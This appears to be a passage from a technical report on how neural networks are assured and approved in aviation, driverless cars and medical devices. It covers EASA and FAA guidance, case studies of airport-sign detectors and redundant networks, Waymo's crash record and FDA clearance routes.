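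For a network that reads airport signs, the W would go roughly as follows. Developers write requirements, for example that the network find 95% of the signs within a given distance. They specify the images they need, collect and label them, choose an architecture and train the network. At the middle peak of the W, they test the trained network on an ordinary computer, using images they kept out of the training set. If it fails, they can improve the data or the training before anyone has built the hardware.

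The remaining steps are closer to conventional development. Developers convert the network into software for the aircraft's computer, follow DO-178C for the code, show that the conversion has not made the network perform worse, and test the complete system against its requirements.

Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that EASA focuses more on the frozen network than on the software that trained it. Developers have to qualify the training software only if they want it to count as evidence. But if they later change the aircraft's computer or the tools that produce its software, they have to determine which of the old evidence is still valid.

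### What replaces the missing evidence

| Obstacle | What DO-178C asks for | What learning assurance asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Traceability | Links from requirements to code and back | A record of how developers made the network, from raw data to installed version, and an explanation of its behaviour that suits engineers and pilots |
| Test design | Tests based on requirements, with structural coverage at Levels A to C | Good results on independent data from the operating conditions, tests with disturbed and abnormal inputs, and a numerical limit on how much worse the network does on new data |
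| Data diversity | Nothing, because ordinary code has no training data | Written requirements for complete, representative and correctly labelled data, and a check of the datasets against them |

Learning assurance adds requirements for data quality but mostly drops the older ones for traceability and coverage. *Runway Sign Classifier*, by Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, compared DO-178C's Level C objectives with EASA's 2023 guidance and found no counterpart for tracing low-level requirements to high-level ones, covering low-level requirements with tests, or statement coverage. Losing statement coverage matters little, but a training record is a poor substitute for tracing requirements. EASA expects additional safety measures where nobody can fully explain the model's internal logic.

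It is also hard to supply the limit on how much worse a network does on new data than on its training data. The MLEAP project found the available bounds inconclusive for deep networks, so applicants will probably have to rely mainly on extensive testing.

### The rules in December 2026

EASA sorts AI systems into four levels by how much they leave to people, according to its paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). A Level 0 system processes information with no link to a decision. A Level 1 system assists a person, a Level 2 system acts under human oversight, and a Level 3 system works with little or no human intervention in real time. These levels are separate from the assurance levels, so a cockpit adviser could be AI Level 1 and assurance level D.

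| Document | What it covers | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | AI Levels 1 and 2 | Published in March 2024 as guidance |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 3 | Adds AI Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Published in June 2026; comments closed on 12 August |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | General specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics at AI Levels 1 and 2 | Published in November 2025; comments closed in March 2026 |
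| ED-324/ARP6983, the joint standard of EUROCAE and SAE | Supervised learning without updates in service, up to assurance level C | Draft |

None of these is a binding rule. The closest is NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment, which is how EASA publishes draft rules for comment. It responds to the requirements of the European Union's AI Act. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that in September EASA still had to respond to the comments, and that a second proposal will apply the general framework to individual fields of aviation. Until the rules are final, EASA handles each application through special conditions and certification review items, which set out what it expects for that product.

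The joint standard has taken longer than planned. According to SAE International & EUROCAE, the first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's page for the European half of the committee, *WG-114*, now lists a target of 31 December 2026. The supporting information and worked examples should follow in mid-2027. A later issue will cover more techniques, such as reinforcement learning. After publication, EASA and the FAA will each still have to recognise the standard, as they did with DO-178C.

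The limit at Level C matches what testing can practically check, whether or not the committee had this in mind. Testers with 100 systems could check the usual target for major failures in four months. But they would need 34 years to check a target of one failure in ten million hours, which is typical for the hazardous failures of Level B.

### The FAA's case-by-case approach

EASA wants to publish general guidance before it approves the first applications, while the FAA prefers to learn from applications and write general rules later. The FAA's 2024 roadmap on AI safety keeps existing methods wherever they work and starts with low-criticality functions. It distinguishes "learned" networks, which are frozen, from "learning" ones, which keep changing in service, and early approvals will go only to learned networks.

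If an applicant proposes something the existing rules do not settle, the applicant and the FAA write an issue paper that describes the problem and records how the applicant may show compliance. This lets the FAA fit the evidence it requires to the product, but other companies cannot be sure the same evidence would be enough for their products.

Bezzecchi and colleagues also report that the FAA has an objection to the joint standard. It thinks the draft concentrates too much on how developers should work and too little on evaluating the network they deliver. The FAA would rather have applicants set requirements for six characteristics of the network and show that the deployed system meets them:

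- how closely its outputs match the expected ones
- what it does inside and outside its operating conditions
- its expected error in use
- the statistical confidence in its outputs
- how much an output changes when the input changes slightly
- whether the data cover all valid inputs

The objection has some merit. The FAA accepts DO-178C, which is also mostly about process, but that process produces code that a reviewer can read. Training produces a file of weights, and Cheng and colleagues' motorway example showed that following the same steps does not guarantee equally safe networks.

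But measuring the finished network doesn't remove the need for a good process. The measurement is only as good as the test data, so an assessor has to know how developers collected and labelled those data. The committee also describes its own approach as performance-based, and in its slides it calls safety in machine learning "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". The dispute therefore seems to be more about emphasis than principle. It could still be expensive if a manufacturer has to prepare separate evidence for each authority.

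### A cruise-level adviser at Level D

Recommended Cruise Level, Collins Aerospace's altitude adviser, shows how the American approach works. The pilot decides whether to follow its suggestions, so the worst effect of an error is minor and the function is at Level D. Collins and the FAA chose it so that they could work out what evidence a network needs without putting a flight at much risk.

Collins began with a white paper that described the network's design, purpose and operating conditions, the training data and how the company had collected and selected them, and the training procedure, including its tools and settings. The paper also gave test results for accuracy, reliability and the function's other requirements. The FAA and Collins used the paper to agree on a means of compliance, and the FAA approved an issue paper recording it. The agreement applies to several technical standard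 orders, which are the FAA's minimum standards for particular kinds of equipment. The network was only one part of a larger piece of software, but the FAA did not treat that as a reason to relax the assurance requirements.

The approval covers the method of showing compliance and does not certify the finished product. It is still an important precedent because the FAA accepted that evidence about data, training and test results can show that a neural network meets existing requirements.

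The precedent is narrow, however, because the three obstacles hardly arise here. At Level D, the missing trace does not violate any objective. The conventional algorithm that the network replaces can presumably give Collins the correct answer for any test input and label as much new training data as the developers want. A network that interprets camera images has no such algorithm to supply answers or labels.

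### An airport-sign reader at Level D

In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel tried the harder case. They designed a network that finds airport signs in images from an aircraft's forward camera, and asked whether it could meet DO-178C's existing objectives. The system is a hypothetical case study, and no authority has approved it.

The assurance level depends on what the aircraft does with the system's output. If the system reads signs aloud to a pilot who can also see them, an error has little effect and Level D is enough. If it brakes automatically when the pilot ignores a no-entry sign, the researchers assign Level C. If it guides an aircraft that taxis by itself, it needs Level B or A.

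They began with the version that reads signs aloud. They found no public collection of airport-sign images, so they generated about 1,000 in the flight simulator FlightGear and kept 500, including 150 for testing. They also labelled about 50 frames from YouTube videos of taxiing aircraft. The written requirements and the training images together served as the software's high-level requirements, and reviewers checked that the two agreed. The team sorted the test images into folders named after the requirements they tested, which gave a simple trace between images and requirements.

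The network had to find at least 95% of the signs, and it found more than 99% in the combined simulated and real test images. Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that the network can meet all the development and verification objectives of Level D, although they left three of the 11 objectives to conventional methods outside the study.

The test result is less solid than the compliance argument. At first the network did worse on the test images than on the validation images, so the team examined the failures, corrected the data, and retrained and retested until the score was high enough. This in effect turned the test images into validation images. A perfect score on the 50 real frames alone would show only that the network misses less than about 6% of signs, which is not quite enough for a 5% limit.

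Some of the pass criteria were also generous. The researchers call their measure precision, but they calculate the share of real signs that the network finds, so false detections on the normal test images don't lower the score. In the tests with poor visibility, the network passed if it either found the sign correctly or reported nothing. Reporting nothing may be acceptable for a system that reads signs aloud, but not for one that has to brake.

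### Two networks for Level C

At Level C, DO-178C adds the low-level requirements and structural coverage that a network can't meet in the usual way. Dmitriev and colleagues dealt with this by keeping the original network, a YOLOv2, and adding a different one, a Faster R-CNN, alongside it. A conventional program called a safety monitor compares the two outputs. If both networks detect the same kind of sign in roughly the same place, the monitor passes on YOLOv2's output. Otherwise it marks the output as invalid.

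They argue that each network then needs only Level D, because the other network and the monitor protect the system against its errors. This argument depends on the networks failing in different ways, so the researchers made them as different as they could. YOLOv2 finds and classifies signs in one step, while Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that might contain a sign. Different people built them, using different programming languages and training software. The researchers trained YOLOv2 on FlightGear images and Faster R-CNN on images from another simulator, X-Plane, because they regard shared data as a significant source of errors common to both networks.

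The study examines 23 objectives. The researchers count 14 as met directly and four as met by testing the trained network instead of the installed code. They credit the remaining five to the two-network architecture, although their table does this for only four. For those four, the second network substitutes for traceability and coverage evidence that no network can supply. The four objectives are identifying low-level requirements that do not come from higher-level ones, tracing low-level requirements upwards, covering low-level requirements with tests, and statement coverage.

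It is uncertain whether an authority would accept the exchange. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA does not lower a network's assurance level simply because the network is part of a larger system. Redundancy is a better reason to lower it, and engineers already use redundancy to lower the level of conventional components. But they normally know more about how those components fail than about how networks fail.

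The team tagged each image with the data requirements it met and checked that every requirement had images, much as Aravantinos and Diehl had proposed. The data requirements cover three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, and signs between 10 and 16 metres away. But the system requirement, which the team carried over from the earlier study, is to recognise any sign less than 75 metres away. The coverage chart could therefore look complete even if there were no images for most of the required range. A link between system requirements and data requirements ought to expose this kind of gap.

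### What the second network buys

Suppose each network misses 1% of signs. If their errors are independent, both miss the same sign in 0.01 × 0.01 of cases, or 0.01%. That is a hundredfold improvement for the price of a second network. If the errors are correlated, the probability that both miss a sign is

P(both) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

where p is the miss rate of each network and ρ the correlation between their misses. A correlation of only 0.1 raises the joint miss rate to 0.11%, or 11 times as much.

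The two networks' errors are correlated when some signs are harder than others for both. Suppose 2% of signs are partly covered by snow, each network independently misses a random half of these, and neither ever misses a clear sign. Each network still misses 1% of all signs, but both now miss the same sign 0.5% of the time. The table shows the results for 10,000 signs.

| | One network | Two networks, independent errors | Two networks, snow example |
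|---|---|---|---|
| Missed without warning | 100 | 1 | 50 |
| Output marked invalid | 0 | 198 | 100 |
| Reported correctly | 9,900 | 9,801 | 9,850 |

Adding the second network slightly reduces the number of signs the system reports, even if the two networks' errors are independent, because the monitor needs both networks to agree. However, most misses now come with a warning, which is useful if the pilot can take over. If only one network detects a no-entry sign, the system will not brake. Developers could make it brake when either network detects the sign, but it would then brake needlessly more often.

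Training on separate images removes only one cause of correlated errors. Both simulators had to supply images for the same list of airports and conditions, so if the list omitted snow on the signs, neither dataset is likely to include it. The benefit of using two networks depends on how often both are wrong about the same sign. Dmitriev and colleagues did not report this, although they measured how far the two networks' boxes differed. Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 versions of one program is a reason not to assume that the networks fail independently.

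The monitor's tolerance matters too. It divides the area where the two boxes overlap by the total area they cover and requires at least 0.32. Two equal boxes side by side have an overlap of

(1 − s) / (1 + s)

where s is the sideways shift as a fraction of their width. A value of 0.32 corresponds to a shift of about 0.52, so the networks can disagree by half a sign's width and still count as agreeing. The team chose this limit to keep the system available more than 95% of the time on its test images, and not from an estimate of how many errors it would catch. At ten frames a second, 95% availability would still allow one invalid output every two seconds on average.

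### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Two networks can confidently make the same mistake about something new, and comparing them will not reveal it. A runtime monitor can check whether the input resembles the training data and reject the network's output if it does not. In their Level D study, Dmitriev and colleagues suggest doing this with the same neuron output ranges that boundary coverage uses to judge tests. Developers would install these ranges with the network, and in service a neuron output outside its range would suggest an unfamiliar image.

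A monitor that reacts whenever any single neuron leaves its range would raise too many false alarms. If a network has 10,000 neurons, and each leaves its range on one ordinary image in 100,000, independently of the others, nearly 10% of ordinary images will cause an alarm. Dmitriev and colleagues therefore expect that they will need to combine several neurons and choose the layers carefully. Requiring more neurons to leave their ranges at once reduces false alarms, but the monitor then misses more unfamiliar images. It can miss an unfamiliar object if the object activates familiar features at ordinary strengths.

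An assessor needs to know how often a monitor rejects valid inputs and how often it accepts inputs from outside the operating domain. The airport-sign studies measured neither rate, and in 2023 the researchers still listed the detection of unfamiliar inputs as future work. Christensen and colleagues' method for deriving operating conditions from flight records could serve as a monitor for a collision-avoidance system, and its results give some idea of what is possible with simpler inputs. When set to reject about 10% of genuine records, it wrongly accepted 4% of the test points from a region outside the domain.

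Even those rates would cause problems in service. Suppose one state in 1,000 is unfamiliar and the monitor checks 100,000 states. It catches 96 of the 100 unfamiliar ones but also rejects 9,990 ordinary ones, so only about 1% of its alarms are real. Pilots would soon ignore it. Developers could tolerate more false alarms if the system switched to a conventional program without alerting the pilots, but there may be no conventional program that can read signs.

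### Has any network been certified at a higher level?

The closest candidate is PilotEye, a Daedalean system that uses cameras to warn pilots of other aircraft, including gliders that do not broadcast their position. It is meant for Level C, and the FAA and EASA are assessing it together. In an interview for *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era* (Scerri, 2025), the company's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, described much the same process as the W. Daedalean collects images on flights over different regions, trains the network, checks it on separate data and then locks it.

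The expected date of approval has moved several times. Daedalean's roadmap from about 2022 put it in 2023. The company had already applied for approval by then, and both authorities had issued papers on how to assess the network. In *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*, Dubois (2024) reported that EASA's AI programme manager thought a first AI Level 1 approval was possible in 2025. In June 2025, AIN's *Situational intelligence certifiable AI empowering pilots* (2025) gave the end of that year as the expected approval date for PilotEye and its helicopter version, which had passed two of four audits.

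In autumn 2025, AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye* reported that no authority had yet certified a safety-critical AI system for civil aviation. The drone maker Destinus (2026) completed its purchase of Daedalean in January and said the work on civil aircraft would continue. There is no sign that PilotEye or any other network had been approved at Level C or higher by early December 2026, though one may have been approved with little publicity.

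The authorities were working out their policy during the assessment, so the delay does not show that the system performs badly. Gouverneur told AOPA that nobody had tested the new concepts in practice before this project. The policy is still unsettled. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence. The US transport department's repository dates the paper to June 2026, although the research behind it ended in 2024.

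Daedalean's old roadmap also included, for 2024, a Level B version of its landing guidance that would control the aircraft directly in an emergency. Under EASA's current policy, the company could not yet get that version approved.

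## How do cars and medical devices that use neural networks reach the public?

Driverless cars that rely on neural networks to recognise pedestrians already carry paying passengers in several American cities. An aircraft function whose errors could kill someone as easily would fall well outside the draft aviation standard's limit of Level C. The difference is mainly because airlines may not legally fly passengers in an aircraft until an authority has approved its design, whereas American carmakers certify their own vehicles.

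The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, sets minimum standards for equipment such as brakes and lights, and the law requires manufacturers to certify that their vehicles comply (NHTSA, 2020). The agency can test vehicles and order recalls, but it does not approve designs before sale, and no federal standard specifies how well driving software must recognise a pedestrian. *NHTSA proposes rules for US vehicles with automated driving systems* (James, 2025) reported that there were no federal regulations specifically for autonomous vehicles and that oversight fell to the states. California requires permits, so it could bar Waymo from freeways in November 2026. NHTSA's *ADS-equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2024) proposed a voluntary review scheme.

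People also judge cars by a lower standard than aircraft. The American death rate in 2013 was about one death per 3.7 million hours of driving, assuming an average speed of 25 miles per hour. The target for a catastrophic failure on an airliner is about 270 times stricter, and such a failure can kill hundreds of people at once. A car can also usually stop if its software cannot handle a situation, but an aircraft in flight cannot.

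### Failures without a fault

Carmakers have safety standards, but American law does not make them compulsory. The oldest, ISO 26262, assumes that people write the software. For *Safely Entering the Deep* (2019), Borg, Englund and colleagues discussed the standard in monthly workshops with experts from the Swedish automotive industry, reviewed the research literature and sent practitioners a questionnaire. The workshops confirmed that ISO 26262 "largely contravenes the nature" of deep neural networks. For instance, the standard calls for engineers to inspect source code and measure structural coverage, but a network may have hundreds of millions of weights that nobody can usefully inspect. Borg and colleagues recommended learning from aerospace, testing whole systems in simulation and building safety cages around networks. Aviation has offered less guidance than they may have hoped, because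 its own standard for neural networks is still a draft.

Standards bodies have since added three documents that suit networks better.

| Document | What it covers | What it leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Hazards caused by malfunctions | How to apply code reviews and coverage to a network |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Hazards that arise without a malfunction | How much risk from unknown situations is acceptable |
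| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI components, including their data, training and testing | How much data is enough and how well the network must perform |
| UL 4600 (first issued in 2020) | The safety case for a whole autonomous product | The argument and the pass marks |

ISO 21448, which SMIRK's developers also followed, sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. For a known hazard, such as a low sun, developers can improve the system or restrict where it operates. They also have to search for unknown hazards until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. This is difficult for the same reason that diversity is hard to measure. ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification rather than a full ISO standard, applies both earlier standards to AI and adds requirements for datasets.

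UL 4600 requires a safety case, the kind of structured argument that accompanied the SMIRK braking system. The top claim might be that a car poses no unreasonable risk to pedestrians on certain streets. Three smaller claims could support it: the detector finds pedestrians early enough, the brakes stop the car in the remaining distance, and the car does not drive in fog. Each smaller claim needs evidence, such as a test report. A reviewer can challenge a specific step in the argument, for instance by pointing out that all the test images came from one district. The standard lists topics the case must address and requires an independent assessment, as well as measurements during use that could prove a claim wrong.

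Developers can make a safety case for a neural network because the case does not depend on any one kind of evidence. If they cannot trace the weights to requirements, they can offer test results, a second sensor or a lower speed limit instead. But the developers choose the argument, and a well-written case can rest on poor data. Waymo checks every new combination of software and hardware against its own acceptance criteria, but does not need federal approval before releasing it.

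### The UN regulation and the AI Act

That may change in countries that approve vehicles before sale. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum adopted common rules for driverless systems on 24 June 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a manufacturer must have an audited safety management system, show that its test methods are credible, record safety data in the car and report on performance in service. The driverless system must drive at least as well as a competent human.

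According to a report of an earlier session on GlobalAutoRegs, the rules rely more on the safety case and on monitoring than on fixed tests with a pass mark. They therefore do not specify how many images or miles are enough. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA called the rules a beginning rather than definitive validation of the technology.

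The rules come in two versions. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that countries can write the first into their own law, whether they approve vehicles or let manufacturers certify their own. The second, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that approve vehicles and recognise each other's approvals. It was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July, and the regulation counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. It can therefore take effect no earlier than the end of January 2027, although UN News had expected the rules to take effect within about a month.

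In the United States, the proposed SELF DRIVE Act would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case and make it available to regulators, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. Smart Cities Dive reports that manufacturers could certify these cases themselves, so NHTSA would see them but would not have to approve them. In June 2026, Holland & Knight (2026) was still unsure whether the responsible House committee would agree on a general bill for autonomous vehicles.

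The European Union has postponed the AI Act's requirements for makers of high-risk systems to manage risks, check data quality and keep records. These duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Cooley, 2026). The EU delayed them partly because the technical standards companies need to show compliance were not ready. Most of these duties do not apply directly to cars, but the Act amends the laws on vehicle approval so that future technical rules for cars must take its requirements into account.

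### Waymo's crash record

Without an approval process, the best public evidence of driverless cars' safety is their crash record. Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had about 180 crashes involving an injury, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,020 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo's count includes every such crash involving contact with one of its cars, whoever was at fault, even if the car had stopped in the road. It excludes crashes in which the car was parked in a valid space.

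Waymo did this analysis itself, but outsiders can check much of it. The company has to report its crashes to NHTSA, it publishes the data, and its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals. The human benchmark comes from police records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Because crash rates vary widely between districts, Waymo gave more weight to the parts of each city where it drives most.

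| Area | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The benchmark varies more than Waymo's own rate, so the size of Waymo's advantage depends heavily on how the analysts built the benchmark. But even if the lowest benchmark, Phoenix's, applied everywhere, Waymo's overall rate would still be about 66% lower.

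The analysts also raised the human injury rate to account for crashes that nobody reports to the police, which NHTSA estimates at 32% of injury crashes. Without this correction, Waymo's advantage would be about 74%. Waymo also had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag inflated, a comparison that doesn't require estimating unreported crashes. This comparison also helps answer the objection that a Waymo sometimes has nobody inside to injure, because its airbags inflate even when it is empty.

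The benchmark does not adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night, and it includes drunk drivers and old cars. A study by the insurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models, so newer vehicles probably explain little of the gap. Drunk and distracted drivers could explain more. The UN rules require a car to match a competent driver, which is a higher standard than the average of all drivers. Waymo has not compared its crash rates with those of sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover.

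The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, independently reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), keeping only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The overall rate was 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. The overall result rests on only 64 Waymo crashes, and Waymo supplied the mileage figures. Nevertheless, errors in the benchmark seem unlikely to explain the whole difference.

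### Deaths, new software and new roads

The record provides much less evidence about deaths. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths over 271 million miles, too few for a reliable comparison. Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough, and it groups deaths with serious injuries instead of reporting them separately. It had about three crashes in the combined category, compared with an expected 58. This is encouraging because deaths and serious injuries often have similar causes, but a fault that rarely caused a crash and usually killed someone when it did could still be missing from the record.

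Waymo also recreated fatal human crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in a simulator. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is evidence about deaths, but it comes from a simulator. It also covers only crashes that humans caused, and a driverless car might have fatal crashes of a different kind.

The figures also combine many software releases, so they do not show how safe the latest one is, although recent releases count for more because the fleet has grown. With the fleet driving over four million miles a week, a release with twice the usual rate of injury crashes would have about 23 in a month instead of 12, which analysts could notice. Serious crashes are much harder to monitor because, at Waymo's average rate, one occurs about every 90 million miles. Even if a new release had three times that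 rate, the fleet would drive for about seven weeks, on average, before the first one.

Waymo's injury rate stayed between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles in all five areas, which is some evidence that performance carries over to new cities. But none of the five gets much snow, and the figures leave out freeways, where Waymo has driven comparatively little. Injury statistics also leave out dangerous behaviour that hurts nobody. In autumn 2026, Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes without a reported collision or injury, so those incidents would not count as injury crashes even if the analysis covered freeways.

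The record also doesn't show how good any one neural network is, because it covers the whole service, including several kinds of sensor, maps and staff who can advise a car remotely. The performance of the whole service is what matters to a passenger, but a developer who wanted to use the same camera network in another car could learn little from the record.

### How the FDA clears medical devices

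The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most medical AI before sale. Its usual route, 510(k), requires the manufacturer to show that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, and requires the manufacturer to show that the device itself is safe and effective. Premarket approval, the strictest route, is mainly for high-risk devices such as implanted pacemakers.

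Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, examined all 168 devices with machine learning that the FDA authorised in 2024. Of these, 159 (94.6%) used the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, called the predicate. The other nine used De Novo. The median time was 151 days for 510(k) and 372 days for De Novo. About a third of the predicates were not on the FDA's list of devices with machine learning, so a manufacturer can get a neural network cleared by comparing it with an apparently conventional product. Equivalence depends on what a device is for and how well it performs, and the manufacturer does not have to explain individual weights.

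The FDA's list of AI-based medical devices had grown to 1,614 by September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). Most of these devices help doctors read scans, and a doctor who checks the result can catch some errors.

Few of these devices have public evidence that they improve patients' health. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of every device on the list in December 2025. They found registered trials for 34, and only three of those measured outcomes such as deaths or serious illness. The title somewhat overstates the evidence, because the researchers relied partly on links in the FDA's public summaries and could have missed trials that the summaries did not mention. Many more devices have been through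 accuracy studies, which can show that a network finds tumours but not that using it helps patients live longer.

Recalls give some indication of whether such studies matter. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 devices, including 7.8% of those without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. But much of this difference may have other causes. Products that combine software with hardware, for instance, had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone. After adjusting for such factors, the researchers estimated that a typical device's chance of recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, with large uncertainty around both figures. The most commonly reported problems involved how people used the devices, which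 an accuracy study might not reveal.

### Changes approved in advance

Manufacturers often want to retrain a network after release. The FDA allows this under a predetermined change control plan, which it describes in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The manufacturer specifies the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and what effects they could have. The FDA reviews the plan together with the original device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission.

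Suppose a company plans to retrain a lung-nodule detector on images from another brand of scanner. Its plan could specify how to collect and label the images, which separate images to use for testing, and the lowest acceptable score on both the old scanners and the new one. This approach is more flexible than aviation's current policy, and it gives regulators more control than they have under American law over updates to driverless cars. It still depends on good test images, with fresh ones for each round of retraining. Almarie and colleagues found such plans in only 28 of the 168 summaries from 2024, when the policy was still new.

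### What manufacturers disclose about their data

Doctors often cannot find out whether a network suits a particular group of patients. Of the 168 public summaries, 73 reported the patients' sex and 26 (15.5%) their race or ethnicity. Only 49 gave both sensitivity (the share of ill patients the device detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears). An earlier review found even less disclosure, with race or ethnicity reported for only 3.6% of the devices authorised up to 2023. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found no report of the study population's demographics for 95.5% of devices, and no reported assessment of bias for 91.3%.

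A device's data may have been varied, and the FDA may have checked it, even if the public summary doesn't say so. AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices* quotes the agency as saying that its review includes "an evaluation of appropriate study diversity". But outsiders cannot check how thorough that evaluation was. They would also need more than demographic figures to judge the data's variety. In the experiment with chest X-rays, the make of the scanner affected performance more than the patients' sex did, and a summary could list age, sex and ethnicity in full without mentioning the scanner.

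### Judging by results or by prior evidence

The strongest argument for judging by results is that safety requirements exist to prevent deaths and injuries, and people can also be hurt while regulators wait for better evidence. Waymo estimates that its fleet prevents about one serious-injury crash every eight days. If this is right, a regulator who had kept the cars off the road until someone could trace their weights to requirements would have allowed dozens of people to be seriously hurt. There is also little proof that the traditional kinds of evidence make even hand-written software safer.

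Waymo also cites a RAND Corporation modelling study, which found that releasing slightly safer automated cars early could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. But this assumes that the cars are already safer than human drivers when released, which crash statistics cannot show until the cars have driven a long way.

The strongest argument for demanding evidence of safety before release is that pedestrians never agreed to take part in the test. Somebody also has to decide that the first driverless mile is safe enough. A bad update can reach every car in a fleet, whereas one drunk driver endangers only the people nearby. Waymo's record also can't be used to judge its competitors. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes for the robotaxi company Cruise and ten for Zoox, but it could not calculate a crash rate for either because companies must report crashes but not mileage.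 Regulators cannot judge companies by their results while only Waymo publishes the necessary figures.

Failures are even harder to spot in medicine. A car crash is obvious, but a missed tumour may come to light a year later, and people may not connect it with the software that analysed the scan. Relying on user reports would therefore miss many failures.

Waymo's record is good enough to justify its service on the kinds of city street where it has driven most, even though nobody can fully explain its networks. Approving a new software release, service in a snowy city or another company's car requires separate evidence. Companies can limit the risk by starting with a safety driver, then running a few cars without one, and expanding only as the results come in. The evidence required before each step can then be proportional to the number of people exposed.

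Medical developers can measure results before general release, an option carmakers mostly lack. In a randomised trial, consenting patients are randomly assigned to receive care with or without the device. A trial would provide direct evidence of benefit or harm for a network whose errors could delay treatment, but it would be excessive for software that only measures an organ on a scan.
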